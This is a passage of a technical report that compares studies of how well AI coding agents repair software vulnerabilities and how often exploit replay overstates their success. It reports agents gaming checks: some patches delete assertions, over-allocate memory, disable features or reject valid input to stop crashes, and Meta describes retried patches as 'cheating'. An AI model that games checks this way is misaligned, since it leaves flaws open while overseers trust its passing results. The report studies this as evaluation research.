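Garg and Degiovanni tested 14 models on 15 real vulnerabilities and 41 artificial variants of them. For each one, a model was given a single vulnerable function and one attempt to fix it. The models included versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, LLaMA 3 and Mistral, all much older than those on the CyberBench leaderboard. An earlier project had made the variants by using a language model to alter patched code, keeping only the alterations that failed the same exploit tests in the same way as the original flaw.

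In one case, a networking library let attackers reach restricted directories by putting ".." into a web address. The maintainers' fix checked the finished address for dots. The artificial variant ran the same check on a parameter's name instead, so it missed the attack.

Eight of the 15 real vulnerabilities (53%) were patched by at least one model, compared with 10 of the 41 artificial ones (24%). Garg and Degiovanni take this as a sign that the models have trouble generalising beyond familiar vulnerabilities. That may be true, but 17 of the artificial vulnerabilities are variants of just two, ten of one and seven of the other, and no model patched any of them. Without those 17, the artificial figure rises to 10 of 24 (42%).

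The study also shows that a patch can fail the replay more because of the test set-up than because of the model. Fixing the XML flaw required a code change and a library upgrade. Most models made the code change, but they had no access to the file that selects the library version. Their patches were inadequate because the malicious image could still expose a private file.

In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) collected 319 patches for 64 of the Vul4J vulnerabilities, with five patches for nearly every vulnerability. Al-Maamari calls the model that generated them Gemini 2.0 Flash in one place and Gemini 3.0 Flash in another, and Google has since released newer models than either. Each patch had to compile, stop the exploit and pass the project's full test suite.

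| Outcome | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the exploit and passes the test suite | 79 | 24.8% |
| Stops the exploit but fails the test suite | 1 | 0.3% |
| Leaves the exploit working but passes the test suite | 33 | 10.3% |
| Leaves the exploit working and fails the test suite | 164 | 51.4% |
| Does not compile | 42 | 13.2% |

Al-Maamari calls the 79 patches in the top row fully correct, but under this report's definition they are plausible patches, because nobody compared them with the maintainers' fixes by hand.

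The 51.4% also sounds worse than it is, and it is a less serious result than the failure to stop the exploit. Failing a single one of the project's tests was enough to put a patch in that category. Only 112 patches passed them all, so the median patch must have failed at least one, but it still passed 99.9% as many tests as the human fix did. Dozens of the patches in this group therefore broke very little. In some cases the failing test may have been the exploit test itself, since Vul4J takes some exploit tests from the projects.

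Success varied with the type of flaw. The model fixed infinite loops in 45% of attempts, but none of its 40 patches for input-validation flaws worked. Those 40 patches cover only about eight vulnerabilities, so the exact rates aren't very reliable.

Ordinary tests are not a substitute for replaying the exploit. A team that relied on them would have shipped the 33 patches that passed the test suite but left the exploit working. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (giovannigatti, 2026) gives an example from a test of five models on 20 Python vulnerabilities, with security tests hidden from the models. JupyterHub, a server for shared programming notebooks, had a protection against forged web requests that exempted too many kinds of request. GPT-5.4-mini found the right file but removed the wrong exemption, so its patch passed every regression test but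 left the vulnerability open.

### Vul4Py and the value of a second check

Neither Java study shows how many patches that stop an exploit are actually correct. Bui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Vul4Py*, measured this on 100 vulnerabilities from 60 Python projects. Every task has an exploit test and a set of functional tests from the project. (VulnRepairEval, an earlier benchmark of 23 Python vulnerabilities, uses exploits alone.)

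The exploit tests come from the maintainers' fixes. Bui and colleagues kept a test only if it checked behaviour relevant to security, exercised the code the fix changed, and matched the published description of the vulnerability. It also had to fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the fixed one.

Bui and colleagues then tried six systems. Three of them, OpenHands, Trae Agent and SWE-agent, are agents that can edit files and run tests, and all three used Claude Sonnet 4. The fourth, APPATCH, is a specialised repair tool that the team adapted from C and C++. It used the same model but could not run the code. The last two were Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, prompted directly. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

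Two researchers independently reviewed the patches that passed both sets of tests and accepted only those equivalent to the maintainers' fixes.

| System | Stops the exploit | Also passes functional tests | Correct on manual inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 51 | 43 | 41 |
| Trae Agent | 33 | 30 | 29 |
| SWE-agent | 27 | 24 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted directly | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| APPATCH | 3 | 2 | 2 |
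| GPT-4o, prompted directly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 119 | 104 | 98 |

Of the 119 patches that stopped the exploit, 15 failed the functional tests, a false discovery rate of 12.6%. Reviewers rejected another 6 by hand because they left out conditions that the maintainers' fix handled and the tests did not cover, which raises the rate to 21 out of 119, or 17.6%. That rate may be slightly too high, because Bui and colleagues suspect that some of the 15 failed only because of brittle tests, and nobody reviewed those patches by hand.

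These rates are well below the 42% that Yu, Shi and colleagues found, but that study used developer tests only as the stricter check. In Vul4Py, the exploit test is already a developer test, so a patch that handled only the original attack might fail it and be left out of the calculation. Bui and colleagues also told every system which files and lines the human fix had changed, which made it harder to patch the wrong place.

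Al-Maamari found almost no patches that scored just below a perfect mark, and concluded that repeated prompting was unlikely to fix the failed ones. The scoring formula largely explains the lack of near-perfect scores, because half of the score depends on whether the exploit test passes. A patch that nearly stops the exploit therefore gets no more than 0.5, the same limit as one that makes no progress on it. In Vul4Py, Claude Sonnet 4 produced 4 correct patches when prompted directly and 41 when OpenHands let it run tests and revise its work. The repeated attempts probably helped, though OpenHands also gave the model access to the whole project, which may account for some of the improvement.

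### Why a failed replay proves more than a passed one

If an exploit that worked on the vulnerable build still works after the patch, the fix is inadequate. A single counterexample shows that the security condition doesn't hold, no matter how sensible the patch looks or how many other tests it passes.

The main exception is a faulty exploit test. In giovannigatti's experiment, Claude Sonnet wrote the security tests because many of the maintainers' fixes had none. Five of these tests rejected valid fixes, and correcting them raised each model's score by 3 to 7 percentage points. Tests that rely on sanitizer errors are less prone to this kind of mistake.

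A passed replay is much weaker evidence, since other inputs or routes may still reach the flaw and the patch may have broken something else. *KGym* acknowledges that a patch can stop the kernel from crashing and still significantly change what the kernel does. Mathai and colleagues later reviewed 79 kernel patches by hand and reported that 32% of the patches their agent produced were equivalent to the developers' fixes. The others are not all wrong, because a bug can have more than one good fix, but a successful replay doesn't show which ones are good.

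*Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), by Team Atlanta at Georgia Tech, tested ten combinations of agent and model on 63 crashes from a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. Each patch had to compile, pass the project's existing tests and stop the original crash. An agent that failed could see the error and try again, up to three attempts in all. The team then reviewed the patches by hand and found that about 20% of those that passed were still wrong for the best combination, and about 40% for the worst.

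Across all the combinations there were 145 such patches, some with more than one fault:

- In 55 cases, the patch changed normal behaviour. Several agents added a correct check for a missing value but also made the function return early, so it skipped the rest of its work.
- In 38 cases, the patch treated the symptom. Some agents reset a bad pointer at the place where the program crashed, but did not fix the shared code that should have set it properly.
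- In 28 cases, the patch had an incomplete or weak check. One check on the size of a memory request had such a generous limit that an attacker could still make the program reserve a huge amount of memory.

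## Fixes applied to the wrong component

A check added where a program crashes can leave the defect in place, as in the image viewer example. The defect may even be in a different component of the program.

### A compiler defect that crashes the virtual machine

CVE-2022-1276, a flaw in mruby, shows how this happens. The mruby compiler translates a Ruby script into bytecode, a compact list of instructions, and a virtual machine then runs the bytecode. The crash occurs in the virtual machine, but Shen and colleagues trace it to the compiler:

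1. If a call has 14 arguments or fewer, the compiler puts each one in its own register, a slot that holds one value. If a call has 15 or more, the compiler must pack them into an array and put the array in a single register.
2. The compiler also turns an assignment such as `text[i, j] = value` into a call. It passes the values in the square brackets plus two extra arguments: one for keywords and one for the value on the right.
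3. With 13 values in the brackets, the total is 15, so the compiler should pack them. One of its checks compared the number in the brackets with 14 instead of 13, so the arguments stayed unpacked.
4. The virtual machine receives a count of 15, which is supposed to mean that the arguments are packed. It therefore treats the contents of the first register as the address of an array.
5. The register actually holds an ordinary value. The virtual machine reads from a meaningless address, and the sanitizer stops it.

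The maintainers corrected the compiler. In the GitHub commit message for *codegen.c*, they explain that packing has to start at 13 because two more arguments are coming. The AI agent instead patched the virtual machine to check that the first register holds an array before unpacking it. With this patch, the original exploit no longer works.

The agent protected only one of the virtual machine's several routines that read arguments. A similar assignment to an array instead of a string still reads out of bounds. The patch can also replace a crash with a wrong answer and no warning. If the first value in the brackets is an array, the new check passes and the virtual machine unpacks that array as if it were the whole argument list.

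OSV's *CVE-2022-1276* (2022) entry describes an out-of-bounds read in `mrb_get_args`, the virtual machine function that crashes, but doesn't mention the compiler, where the defect is.

AI agents can sometimes trace a crash back this far. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* describes another mruby bug, in which the compiler replaced a two-byte instruction with a three-byte one after it had set a jump's destination. The jump then landed in the middle of an instruction, and the virtual machine eventually read past the end of a table. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.2, wrote its own tool to display the bytecode, noticed that the jump was one byte off, and fixed the compiler. Kumushi, the agent that the paper introduces to find root causes, instead added a check in the virtual machine. Kumushi ranks functions by the evidence linking them to the crash, and none of its evidence led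 back to the compiler.

### How often the fix belongs away from the crash

Sijwali, Lakshmanan and colleagues (2026), in *RootSink*, measured how far real fixes are from the crashes they prevent. They reproduced 1,954 crashes in C and C++ programs and confirmed that the fixed versions ran cleanly. In half of the cases, the maintainers' fix did not touch the file where the program crashed. In 21% of the 1,763 cases where the researchers could compare the fix with every file on the crash stack, the fix touched none of those files.

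Fixes often include unrelated changes, so Sijwali and colleagues also applied each block of changed lines on its own and replayed the exploit. If a single block stopped the crash, they recorded its location as a tested repair site. They could determine the position of 1,162 of these sites relative to the crash.

| Location of the repair | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within five lines of the crash | 234 | 20% |
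| Elsewhere in the crashing function | 209 | 18% |
| In a caller of that function | 306 | 26% |
| Off the crash stack | 413 | 36% |

A tested repair site is a place where a change works, but the defect may be elsewhere. The test replays only one exploit, so a block close to the crash may only guard against the symptom. Two raters independently reviewed 53 of the sites, and one judged 68% to be the defect while the other judged 92%.

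AI agents tend to edit functions on the crash stack even when the maintainers did not. Shen and colleagues examined the patches that Codex wrote for SEC-bench with GPT-5.6 Sol, and 81% of them changed a function on the crash stack. In 92 of the benchmark's 300 tasks, the maintainers' fix changed no function on the stack. In those tasks, 64% of the agent's patches changed one, and those patches still stopped the original exploit.

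### Why models miss the defect

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *VulnRepairEval* that the main obstacle for the models of that time was localisation, or finding the code responsible for a flaw. They started with 448 vulnerabilities in Python projects and searched about 2,500 linked web pages for working exploits. The final benchmark has 23 vulnerabilities of nine types, published between 2017 and 2024.

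Each model received the full source of the files that the maintainers had fixed, but no description of the flaw. It had to return either a patch or a statement that the code needed no change. The harness then replayed the exploit with and without the patch, in two otherwise identical containers.

Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed the most vulnerabilities, 5 of the 23 (21.7%). DeepSeek R1 fixed 4 and DeepSeek V3 fixed 3. Four of the 12 models, including GPT-4o, fixed none, and the average was about 7%. These scores are out of date, since much stronger models have replaced all of the ones tested.

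The breakdown of failures is more informative. Wang and colleagues analysed six reasoning models and found that they commonly missed the vulnerable code in 60–78% of attempts. (The lowest figure was 57%.) Taken together, the six models made 138 attempts:

- 14 fixed the vulnerability.
- 92 missed the vulnerable code.
- 32 found it but produced a faulty patch.

Localisation therefore accounts for 92 of the 124 failures, or 74%. But "missed" also includes cases where a model decided that no fix was needed. DeepSeek R1 noticed that one regular expression could take a very long time to run, but judged the risk small and left it alone. DeepSeek V3, which was not one of the six, declared the code safe in 20 of 23 cases, and the three patches it wrote all stopped the exploit. An agent that has been told about a vulnerability is much less likely to decide that the code needs no fix. But these models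 were given the right files, whereas an agent normally has to search a whole repository.

Telling the models the type of vulnerability gave mixed results. Letting them explore the code in several steps with the SWE-agent framework helped some models. DeepSeek V3 went from 3 fixes to 6 (26.1%), but DeepSeek R1 fell from 4 to 1. Wang and colleagues partly attribute DeepSeek V3's gain to its habit of filtering inputs instead of changing the faulty logic. Filtering blocks the exploit but may leave the root cause in place, so replaying the exploit can't show how many of the six patches fixed the underlying flaw.

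An agent can also find the right place and then edit a different one. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* reports on 24 bugs in C and C++ that PatchAgent, an earlier repair agent, failed to fix in any of ten runs. For 9 of the bugs, PatchAgent never found or examined the location the developers fixed. For another 9, it looked at the correct line but edited something else. For the remaining 6, it stayed on the correct line, but its patches did not compile or did not stop the crash.

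Codex similarly abandoned the right fix while repairing libsndfile, an audio library. A malformed file could specify an impossible block size, which later made the decoder write past the end of its buffer. Codex identified the exact check needed when the program first reads the block size. After reading more of the surrounding code, it dropped most of that check and added limits inside the decoding loop, where the crash occurred.

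### How PATCHBENCH constructs its tasks

PATCHBENCH tests whether agents can fix a defect that the crash stack does not reveal. Shen and colleagues built it from ARVO, a collection of reproducible crashes found by OSS-Fuzz, in seven steps:

1. Identify the functions that the maintainers' fix changed. If the fix changed a macro or a data structure, use the functions that rely on it when the PoC runs.
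2. Measure how much the route to those functions overlaps with the crash stack.
3. Keep only vulnerabilities whose fixes are off the crash stack and whose overlap is at most one half.
4. Move each vulnerability into newer code. Reversing the maintainers' fix gives a change that reintroduces the flaw. The researchers search the project's history for the newest version where that change applies, the program compiles, the PoC causes the same sanitizer error, and the original fix still removes it.
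5. Rewrite the code around the flaw without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables, restructuring loops or moving a condition into a new function. The original patch then no longer applies, so an agent can't succeed by repeating one it remembers from training.
6. Write a reference fix by hand, based on the maintainers' fix but without its unrelated changes. Discard the task if the maintainers' fix missed the root cause.
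7. Discard the task if the fuzzer doesn't work on it or the project has no usable unit tests.

This left 213 tasks from 32 projects.

The overlap score in step 2 compares two lists of functions. One is the crash stack, F_c. The other, F_p, is the call stack at the moment when the PoC first reaches a function that the fix changed. The score is the number of functions on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

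ρ = |F_p ∩ F_c| ÷ |F_p ∪ F_c|

In the earlier image viewer example, the crash stack might contain `main`, `open_picture`, `draw` and `copy_pixels`. When the program enters the function with the faulty multiplication, the stack might contain `main`, `open_picture`, `read_header` and `compute_size`. The stacks share two of their six distinct functions, so ρ is 2/6, or 0.33. The faulty function, `compute_size`, isn't on the crash stack, so this bug would qualify.

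### Generating exploit variants and harmless inputs

Shen and colleagues run two ten-minute rounds of fuzzing. In the first, which is directed, a tool called ConcFuzz starts from the PoC, follows its path through the program up to a chosen branch, and then takes a different route. Many of the resulting inputs pass through the code that a patch is likely to change. The second round is undirected. It starts from at most ten inputs and is meant to cover as much of the program as possible. The directed round found a median of 33 new exploit variants per vulnerability, compared with 4 for the undirected round.

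The researchers then run every input on the vulnerable program and on the program with the reference fix.

| Vulnerable program | Program with reference fix | Use in grading |
|---|---|---|
| Target sanitizer error | No error | Exploit variant |
| No error | No error | Harmless input |
| Sanitizer error | Sanitizer error | Not used |

The security check replays every exploit variant, including the original PoC, to test the security condition defined earlier. Three more checks test the semantic condition:

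- The harmless inputs must not cause a sanitizer error.
- On those inputs, the program must produce the same output as the version with the reference fix. This can be a decoded value, a generated file or some other result, depending on the program.
- The program must pass every unit test that the version with the reference fix passes.

A task counts as solved only if the patch passes both the security check and all three semantic checks.

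For flaws that don't cause a crash, somebody has to write the exploit variants. *P2Patch* gives an example from plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. A malicious archive could write files outside the destination folder. The first fix checked whether each file's path began with the text of the folder's path, so if the folder was named `target`, files in a neighbouring folder named `target_EVIL` also passed. The maintainers had put their fix in the right place, and it blocked the reported attack, but they didn't close this gap until more than nine years later.

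*P2Patch* also tested patches against its own set of 324 exploits, which were kept hidden from the repair agents. The exploits covered 101 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs, and each one worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the officially fixed one. Patches that Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote in a single pass blocked an average of 78.1% of the exploits for each vulnerability. The full cycle of attack and repair raised the average to 84.7%, but some exploits that the official fix stops still got through.

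### What the agents scored

Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents on PATCHBENCH. They instructed each agent to fix the root cause and gave it the repository, the sanitizer report, the PoC, and commands to compile the program and replay the exploit. The agents had no web access and, in most cases, a budget of $5 per task.

The table shows six of the agents. Atlantis, Team Atlanta's entry in the DARPA competition, had a budget of up to $20 per task because it runs four groups of agents at once.

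| Agent | Stops original exploit | Passes security check | Passes semantic checks | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
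| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |

Across all 11 agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the original exploit, but the agents solved only 45.3% of tasks, which gives the inflation factor of 1.83 mentioned earlier. Exploit replay also ranks the agents incorrectly. OpenHands with GPT-5 stopped far more of the original exploits than OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks.

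Codex's patches stopped the original exploit in 207 tasks. Exploit variants defeated 33 of those patches. Another 48 survived every variant but failed a semantic check, which left 126 solved tasks. Testing with variants alone would have missed more than half of the 81 rejected patches.

The most common fault, found in 41 of those 81 patches, was an incomplete check near the place where the program crashed. In RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged one list just before the program would have written past its end, but other inputs could still carry the same bad values into different lists.

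Some patches stopped every known crash but left the program working incorrectly. Assimp, a library for 3D models, had a loop that could skip a face of a model without updating its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented an overflow but changed the number of faces and the layout of the model. Other agents deleted the vulnerable feature or made the program reject valid inputs.

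Eighteen Codex patches passed every check except the output comparison. The researchers reviewed all 18 by hand and concluded that none fixed the vulnerability. In 15 of them, the agent had failed to find the faulty condition and changed code further along instead.

*ContraFix* (2026), which describes another repair system, recommends two ways to avoid such failures. If a patch passes the tests but is incomplete, the agent should search for sibling functions that use the same data or implement the same rule. If the agent can't trace the root cause, it should examine where the invalid data first appears as well as where the program crashes.

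Codex reached 61.5% with a budget of $15 per task and did no better with $25. The 67 tasks that no agent solved in the main experiment make up 31% of the benchmark.

Specialised repair systems did worse than general coding agents using the same models. The three leading systems from the DARPA competition solved between 29.6% and 48.4% of the tasks. Their designs may be part of the reason. For example, one component of Atlantis can change only a single function in each patch, which made more sense with the weaker models it was designed for.

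### How far the results apply

PATCHBENCH contains only vulnerabilities whose fixes lie outside the crash stack, so its scores do not represent the success rate for memory errors in general. Such vulnerabilities made up 92 of the 300 tasks (31%) in SEC-bench, and about a third of the repair sites in RootSink were off the stack. Agents would probably do better on a representative sample.

The problem also occurs outside specially selected bugs. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* tested Codex with GPT-5.2 on a more general set of 178 C and C++ bugs. Codex produced 174 patches that stopped the original exploit and passed the project's tests. Twelve hours of fuzzing per bug found exploit variants that defeated 21 of these patches, and experts judged that 34 of the remaining 153 fixed only the symptom. If the experts were right, 55 of the 174 patches (32%) were inadequate, compared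 with 39% for Codex on PATCHBENCH. The two evaluations used different models and checks, so the gap between these figures doesn't measure the effect of selection.

Those 34 patches also suggest that ten-minute fuzzing runs miss some faults, since even twelve hours of fuzzing did not expose the faults in them. When Shen and colleagues reviewed accepted patches by hand, they found that 7.1% of those from Codex left part of the root cause unfixed. Excluding these would lower Codex's score from 59% to about 55%.

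A language model that writes exploits can keep finding new ones for a long time. In *P2Patch*, the success rate was 41% for the first attack, 37% for the second, and about half for the third and fourth, although only 15 patches reached the third attack and 8 reached the fourth. In four runs, the attacker was still succeeding when the experiment ended. Some of these successes may have been reworded versions of earlier exploits, because the software rejected only exact repeats.

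A fix can be valid even if it is in a different place from the maintainers' fix. PATCHBENCH allows for this because it grades the patched program's behavior rather than which lines changed. The finding that 64% of patches edited the crash stack does not account for this, so it shows a tendency to patch there, not how often the patches were wrong.

Researchers do not always agree on the right location for a fix either. Sijwali and colleagues compared 22 of their tested repair sites with PATCHBENCH's hand-written reference fixes for the same bugs. Eight sites were in or near a function that the reference fix changed, six were elsewhere in a file it changed, and eight were in other files.

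Even two patches to the same line can differ in quality. In one case from the Kumushi study, an error made the XML library libxml2 point its reading position at a one-character placeholder. Another function then moved the position back by one, and a third tried to read from there, just before the placeholder. Kumushi and Codex both changed the line that moves the position back. Kumushi's patch prevented the position from moving past the start of the text. Codex's check worked only if the parser had already marked itself as finished, so the error could still occur if the program reached that line before then. The study classed Kumushi's patch as a root-cause fix and Codex's as a symptom fix.

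## Checking that the program still behaves as intended

A patch can pass a security test by disabling the feature under attack or by rejecting valid input as well as malicious input. It may even pass tests with every exploit variant, because a program that rejects all input never processes the input that would crash it.

*DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) gives an example from OpenSC, software for smart cards. One function converts part of a name into a number and uses it as a position in a list, without checking that the list is that long. The maintainers added the missing check. An incorrect patch instead reversed a condition, so the function stopped early whenever it read the name successfully. The crash stopped because the function never used a number to look up an item in the list.

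| Input | Vulnerable program | Maintainers' fix | Incorrect patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name that gives a position outside the list | Crash | Rejected | Rejected |
| Valid name | File created | File created | Rejected |

The incorrect patch also passed the project's own tests, because none of them covered the behaviour it had changed.

### Regression suites

The regression suite is the easiest check on behaviour, since the project already has it. But a patch that does nothing will normally pass, because the unpatched program does. The suite also tends to miss inputs close to the vulnerability, because testing them would have exposed the crash sooner.

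Even a large test suite can miss broken behavior. The programming language PHP has about 18,700 tests, and a patch that broke one of its documented functions passed them.

### Developer tests and PHP's range() function

To write a developer test, maintainers typically run the proof of concept on the fixed program and record what happens as the expected result. Yu and colleagues found that these developer tests take different forms in different projects:

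- In 11 of the 20 projects they studied, the test compares the program's output with a stored copy. For the XML library libxml2, the stored copy includes the full text of an error message.
- In 4 projects, all of them libraries, the test makes a series of calls and checks intermediate results. For the data storage library HDF5, the call that used to crash must now return an error code.
- In 5 projects, mostly interpreters for programming languages, the test is a script that checks its own results.

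The PHP bug shows what a developer test can add. The function `range()` returns a list of evenly spaced values. PHP's documentation allows a mixture of numbers and text, so `range(9.9, '0')` should convert the text `'0'` to a number and count down from 9.9. Instead, it crashed:

1. The function gives each argument a type code. A decimal number gets 5 and ordinary text gets 6. The one-digit text `'0'` gets 7, a code that elsewhere marks an array.
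2. If either code is 6 or more, the function must decide whether to treat the pair as numbers or as text. It added the codes and chose numbers if the total was below 12.
3. A decimal number and ordinary text add up to 11, which gives the right choice. But 9.9 and `'0'` add up to exactly 12, so the function chose text.
4. It then tried to read the number 9.9 as text, and PHP crashed.

The maintainers replaced the addition with a check for whether either code is below 6. If so, the function treats both arguments as numbers. An AI repair system kept the addition and, just before the function reads the text, added a check that raises an error if either argument isn't text.

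| Version of PHP | Result of `range(9.9, '0')` |
|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Crash |
| Maintainers' fix | Ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9 |
| AI patch | Error saying that the first argument must be a valid string |

Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. Only the developer test, which expects the ten numbers, distinguishes them. The AI patch does not seem to leave a security hole, and judging by the published code, it raises the error only on calls that used to crash. But with this patch, the function still doesn't behave as documented.

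### PVBench

To find out how often this happens, Yu and colleagues built PVBench, a benchmark published in March 2026. It contains 209 vulnerabilities from 20 open-source C and C++ projects. Each has a working proof of concept, a regression suite and developer tests. The researchers left out fixes that added a feature, because a developer test might then check for behavior the vulnerable version never had.

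The researchers tested PatchAgent and San2Patch, which specialise in vulnerabilities, and a version of the general coding agent SWE-agent. Each system ran with Claude Sonnet 4 and with GPT-4.1, both since replaced by newer models, and made five attempts at every vulnerability, for a total of 6,270 attempts. The "basic tests" in the table are the exploit replay and the regression suite.

| System and model | Passes basic tests | Also passes developer tests | False discovery rate |
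|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.5% | 50.1% | 40.1% |
| PatchAgent, GPT-4.1 | 76.4% | 44.5% | 41.7% |
| San2Patch, Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.3% | 20.7% | 49.8% |
| San2Patch, GPT-4.1 | 37.9% | 19.6% | 48.2% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.0% | 19.6% | 32.3% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4.1 | 14.4% | 8.3% | 42.0% |
| All | 47.1% | 27.1% | 42.3% |

The bottom row shows that 1,250 of the 2,952 plausible patches failed overall. The systems differed far more in how many plausible patches they wrote than in the share that failed. PatchAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 873 and SWE-agent with GPT-4.1 wrote 150, but about four in ten failed in both cases.

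Whether plausible patches passed the developer tests depended heavily on the vulnerability. For 59 of the 209 vulnerabilities, the systems produced plausible patches in 30 attempts, but none passed. Generating several patches and choosing the most common one would therefore not help with those 59. For another 65, every plausible patch passed.

Yu and colleagues compared the 1,250 failed patches with the maintainers' fixes and sorted them by cause:

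- 680 were in the right place but broke documented behaviour, like the `range()` patch.
- 515 changed a different function from the maintainers' fix, which the researchers took to mean that the system had missed the root cause. In one Python bug, deleting a required attribute from a class caused a crash later, in a general search function. The AI patch checked for a missing value in the search function. The maintainers made Python report the missing attribute when a program tries to create the object.
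- 55 were poor code. One patch for the compiler project LLVM tested for overflow by adding two numbers and checking that the total had grown. The C++ standard doesn't define what happens when such a sum overflows, so a compiler may assume it never does and delete the check.

They also reviewed the 1,702 patches that had passed the developer tests.

| Verdict | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the maintainers' fix | 1,266 | 74.4% |
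| Works, but is harder to justify or maintain | 208 | 12.2% |
| Works, but needs more time or memory | 56 | 3.3% |
| Gets round a check instead of fixing the bug | 172 | 10.1% |

Some of the 172 patches reserved far more memory than the program needed, so that an overrun would do no visible harm. Others deleted an assertion (a line that stops the program if a condition that should always be true is false) or changed a variable just before it so that the condition always held. If the 172 count as wrong too, the false discovery rate rises from 42% to 48%.

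### Three generations of Claude

Le and colleagues used developer tests to see whether newer models write better fixes. They gave three Claude models 112 bugs from 84 projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust, using the same open-source agent for each model. Two of the three authors also worked on PVBench, so this isn't a fully independent check.

| Model | Stops the exploit | Passes regression suite | Passes developer tests | False discovery rate |
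|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

Of Opus 4.7's 112 patches, 33 stopped the exploit but failed the developer tests. Only 6 of the 112 failed the regression suite, so the suite missed at least 27 of the 33.

The developer-test rate rose by 17 percentage points and the exploit rate by 12.5, although Le and colleagues say the developer-test rate improves much more slowly. Their description fits better as a comparison of how much each failure rate fell relative to where it started. The share of bugs where the exploit still worked fell by more than half, from 22.3% to 9.8%, while the share where the patch failed the developer tests fell by less than a third, from 56.2% to 39.3%. Each model had only one run, so small differences in the table mean little.

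The gap was widest in C and C++, where Sonnet 4's fixes stopped the exploit for 23 of 25 bugs (92%) but passed the developer tests for only 9 (36%).

### Agreement with the maintainers, or security?

As with the CPython test described earlier, a patch can fail a developer test and still be secure. The `range()` patch probably is.

PVBench gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If all 680 patches that broke documented behaviour were secure and the other 570 failed patches were not, the false discovery rate for security alone would be about 19% instead of 42%. Both assumptions are untested. The three causes of failure also don't include an over-strict test rejecting a good patch, so nobody knows how many of the 1,250 failed patches were fine. Some benchmarks have had to correct over-strict tests.

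Yu and colleagues argue that developer tests capture both a program's specification and the maintainers' intentions. This is a good defence of the `range()` test, which checks behaviour promised to all users in PHP's documentation. They also point out that most patches passing the tests were equivalent to the maintainers' fixes. This shows that fairly few bad patches pass the tests, but not how often good ones fail.

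Le and colleagues concede that developer tests are an imperfect proxy for whether a patch is acceptable, and that some may be incomplete or too narrow. To limit the problem, they left out bugs whose fixes came with no meaningful test, and used the maintainers' tests instead of writing their own. They recommend publishing the developer-test rate next to the exploit rate and treating the developer-test rate as a lower bound on patch quality.

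The PVBench paper instead describes the same kind of rate as an upper bound. Neither label is reliable, because the tests can reject good patches, and PVBench found bad patches among those that passed.

Developer tests are still a sensible standard for deciding whether to ship a patch, because a fix that breaks documented behavior will need fixing again. However, the 42% failure rate does not mean that 42% of the patches left the vulnerability open.

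### Differential testing against a reference fix

A developer test covers only a few inputs. Differential testing can cover many more by running the program with the AI-generated fix and the program with the reference fix on the same inputs and comparing the results.

Meta built this into AutoPatchBench, which it released in 2025. The benchmark has 136 C and C++ vulnerabilities found by fuzzing, and it checks a patch as follows:

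1. Compile the patched program and replay the original crashing input.
2. Fuzz the program for ten minutes with the set-up that found the original crash.
3. Run the patched program and the reference version on a varied set of inputs from fuzzing, with a debugger attached.
4. Find a point where the two versions are comparable. The two patches may change different functions, so the tool looks for the nearest function whose calls lead to both.
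5. Compare the arguments, return values and local variables just above that point. The tool runs each input three times and ignores values that vary from run to run.

Meta tested several models on 113 of the easier cases, where the root cause was in a single function. The models produced a patch that passed step 1 in about 60% of the cases, but one that passed every step in only 5–11%. Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate fell from 61.1% to 5.3%, a false discovery rate of 91%.

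This is weak evidence about current agents, because the models are old and Meta's patch generator was deliberately simple. It gave the model only the functions on the crash stack and instructed it to rewrite one. If the patch failed, the model tried again. When the model retried within the same conversation, Meta noticed more "cheating", meaning patches that changed or removed code to avoid the crash without fixing its cause.

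Security experts then reviewed 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had survived the fuzzing.

| Experts' verdict | Passed differential testing | Failed differential testing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 0 |
| Incorrect | 7 | 32 |

Differential testing rejected 32 of the 39 incorrect patches and accepted all five correct ones. But 7 of the 12 patches it accepted were incorrect, so a person still had to review all 12. Five correct patches are also too few to show that the method rarely rejects correct ones. A check that wrongly rejected a third of correct patches would still have a 13% chance of accepting all five.

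Some of the accepted errors may come from gaps in the comparison. In several cases the original crashing input never reached the code that the reference fix had changed, so there was nothing to compare. If both versions ran out of time, Meta counted them as matching.

Comparing internal values can also be too strict, since two correct patches may compute different intermediate values and still return the same output. PATCHBENCH avoids this problem by comparing only the output. However, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* notes that two patches can return different but equally permissible results, or differ only on inputs whose handling nobody specified. A difference in output is the strongest evidence against a patch when the program is supposed to accept the input and its requirements determine the correct result, as they do for `range(9.9, '0')`.

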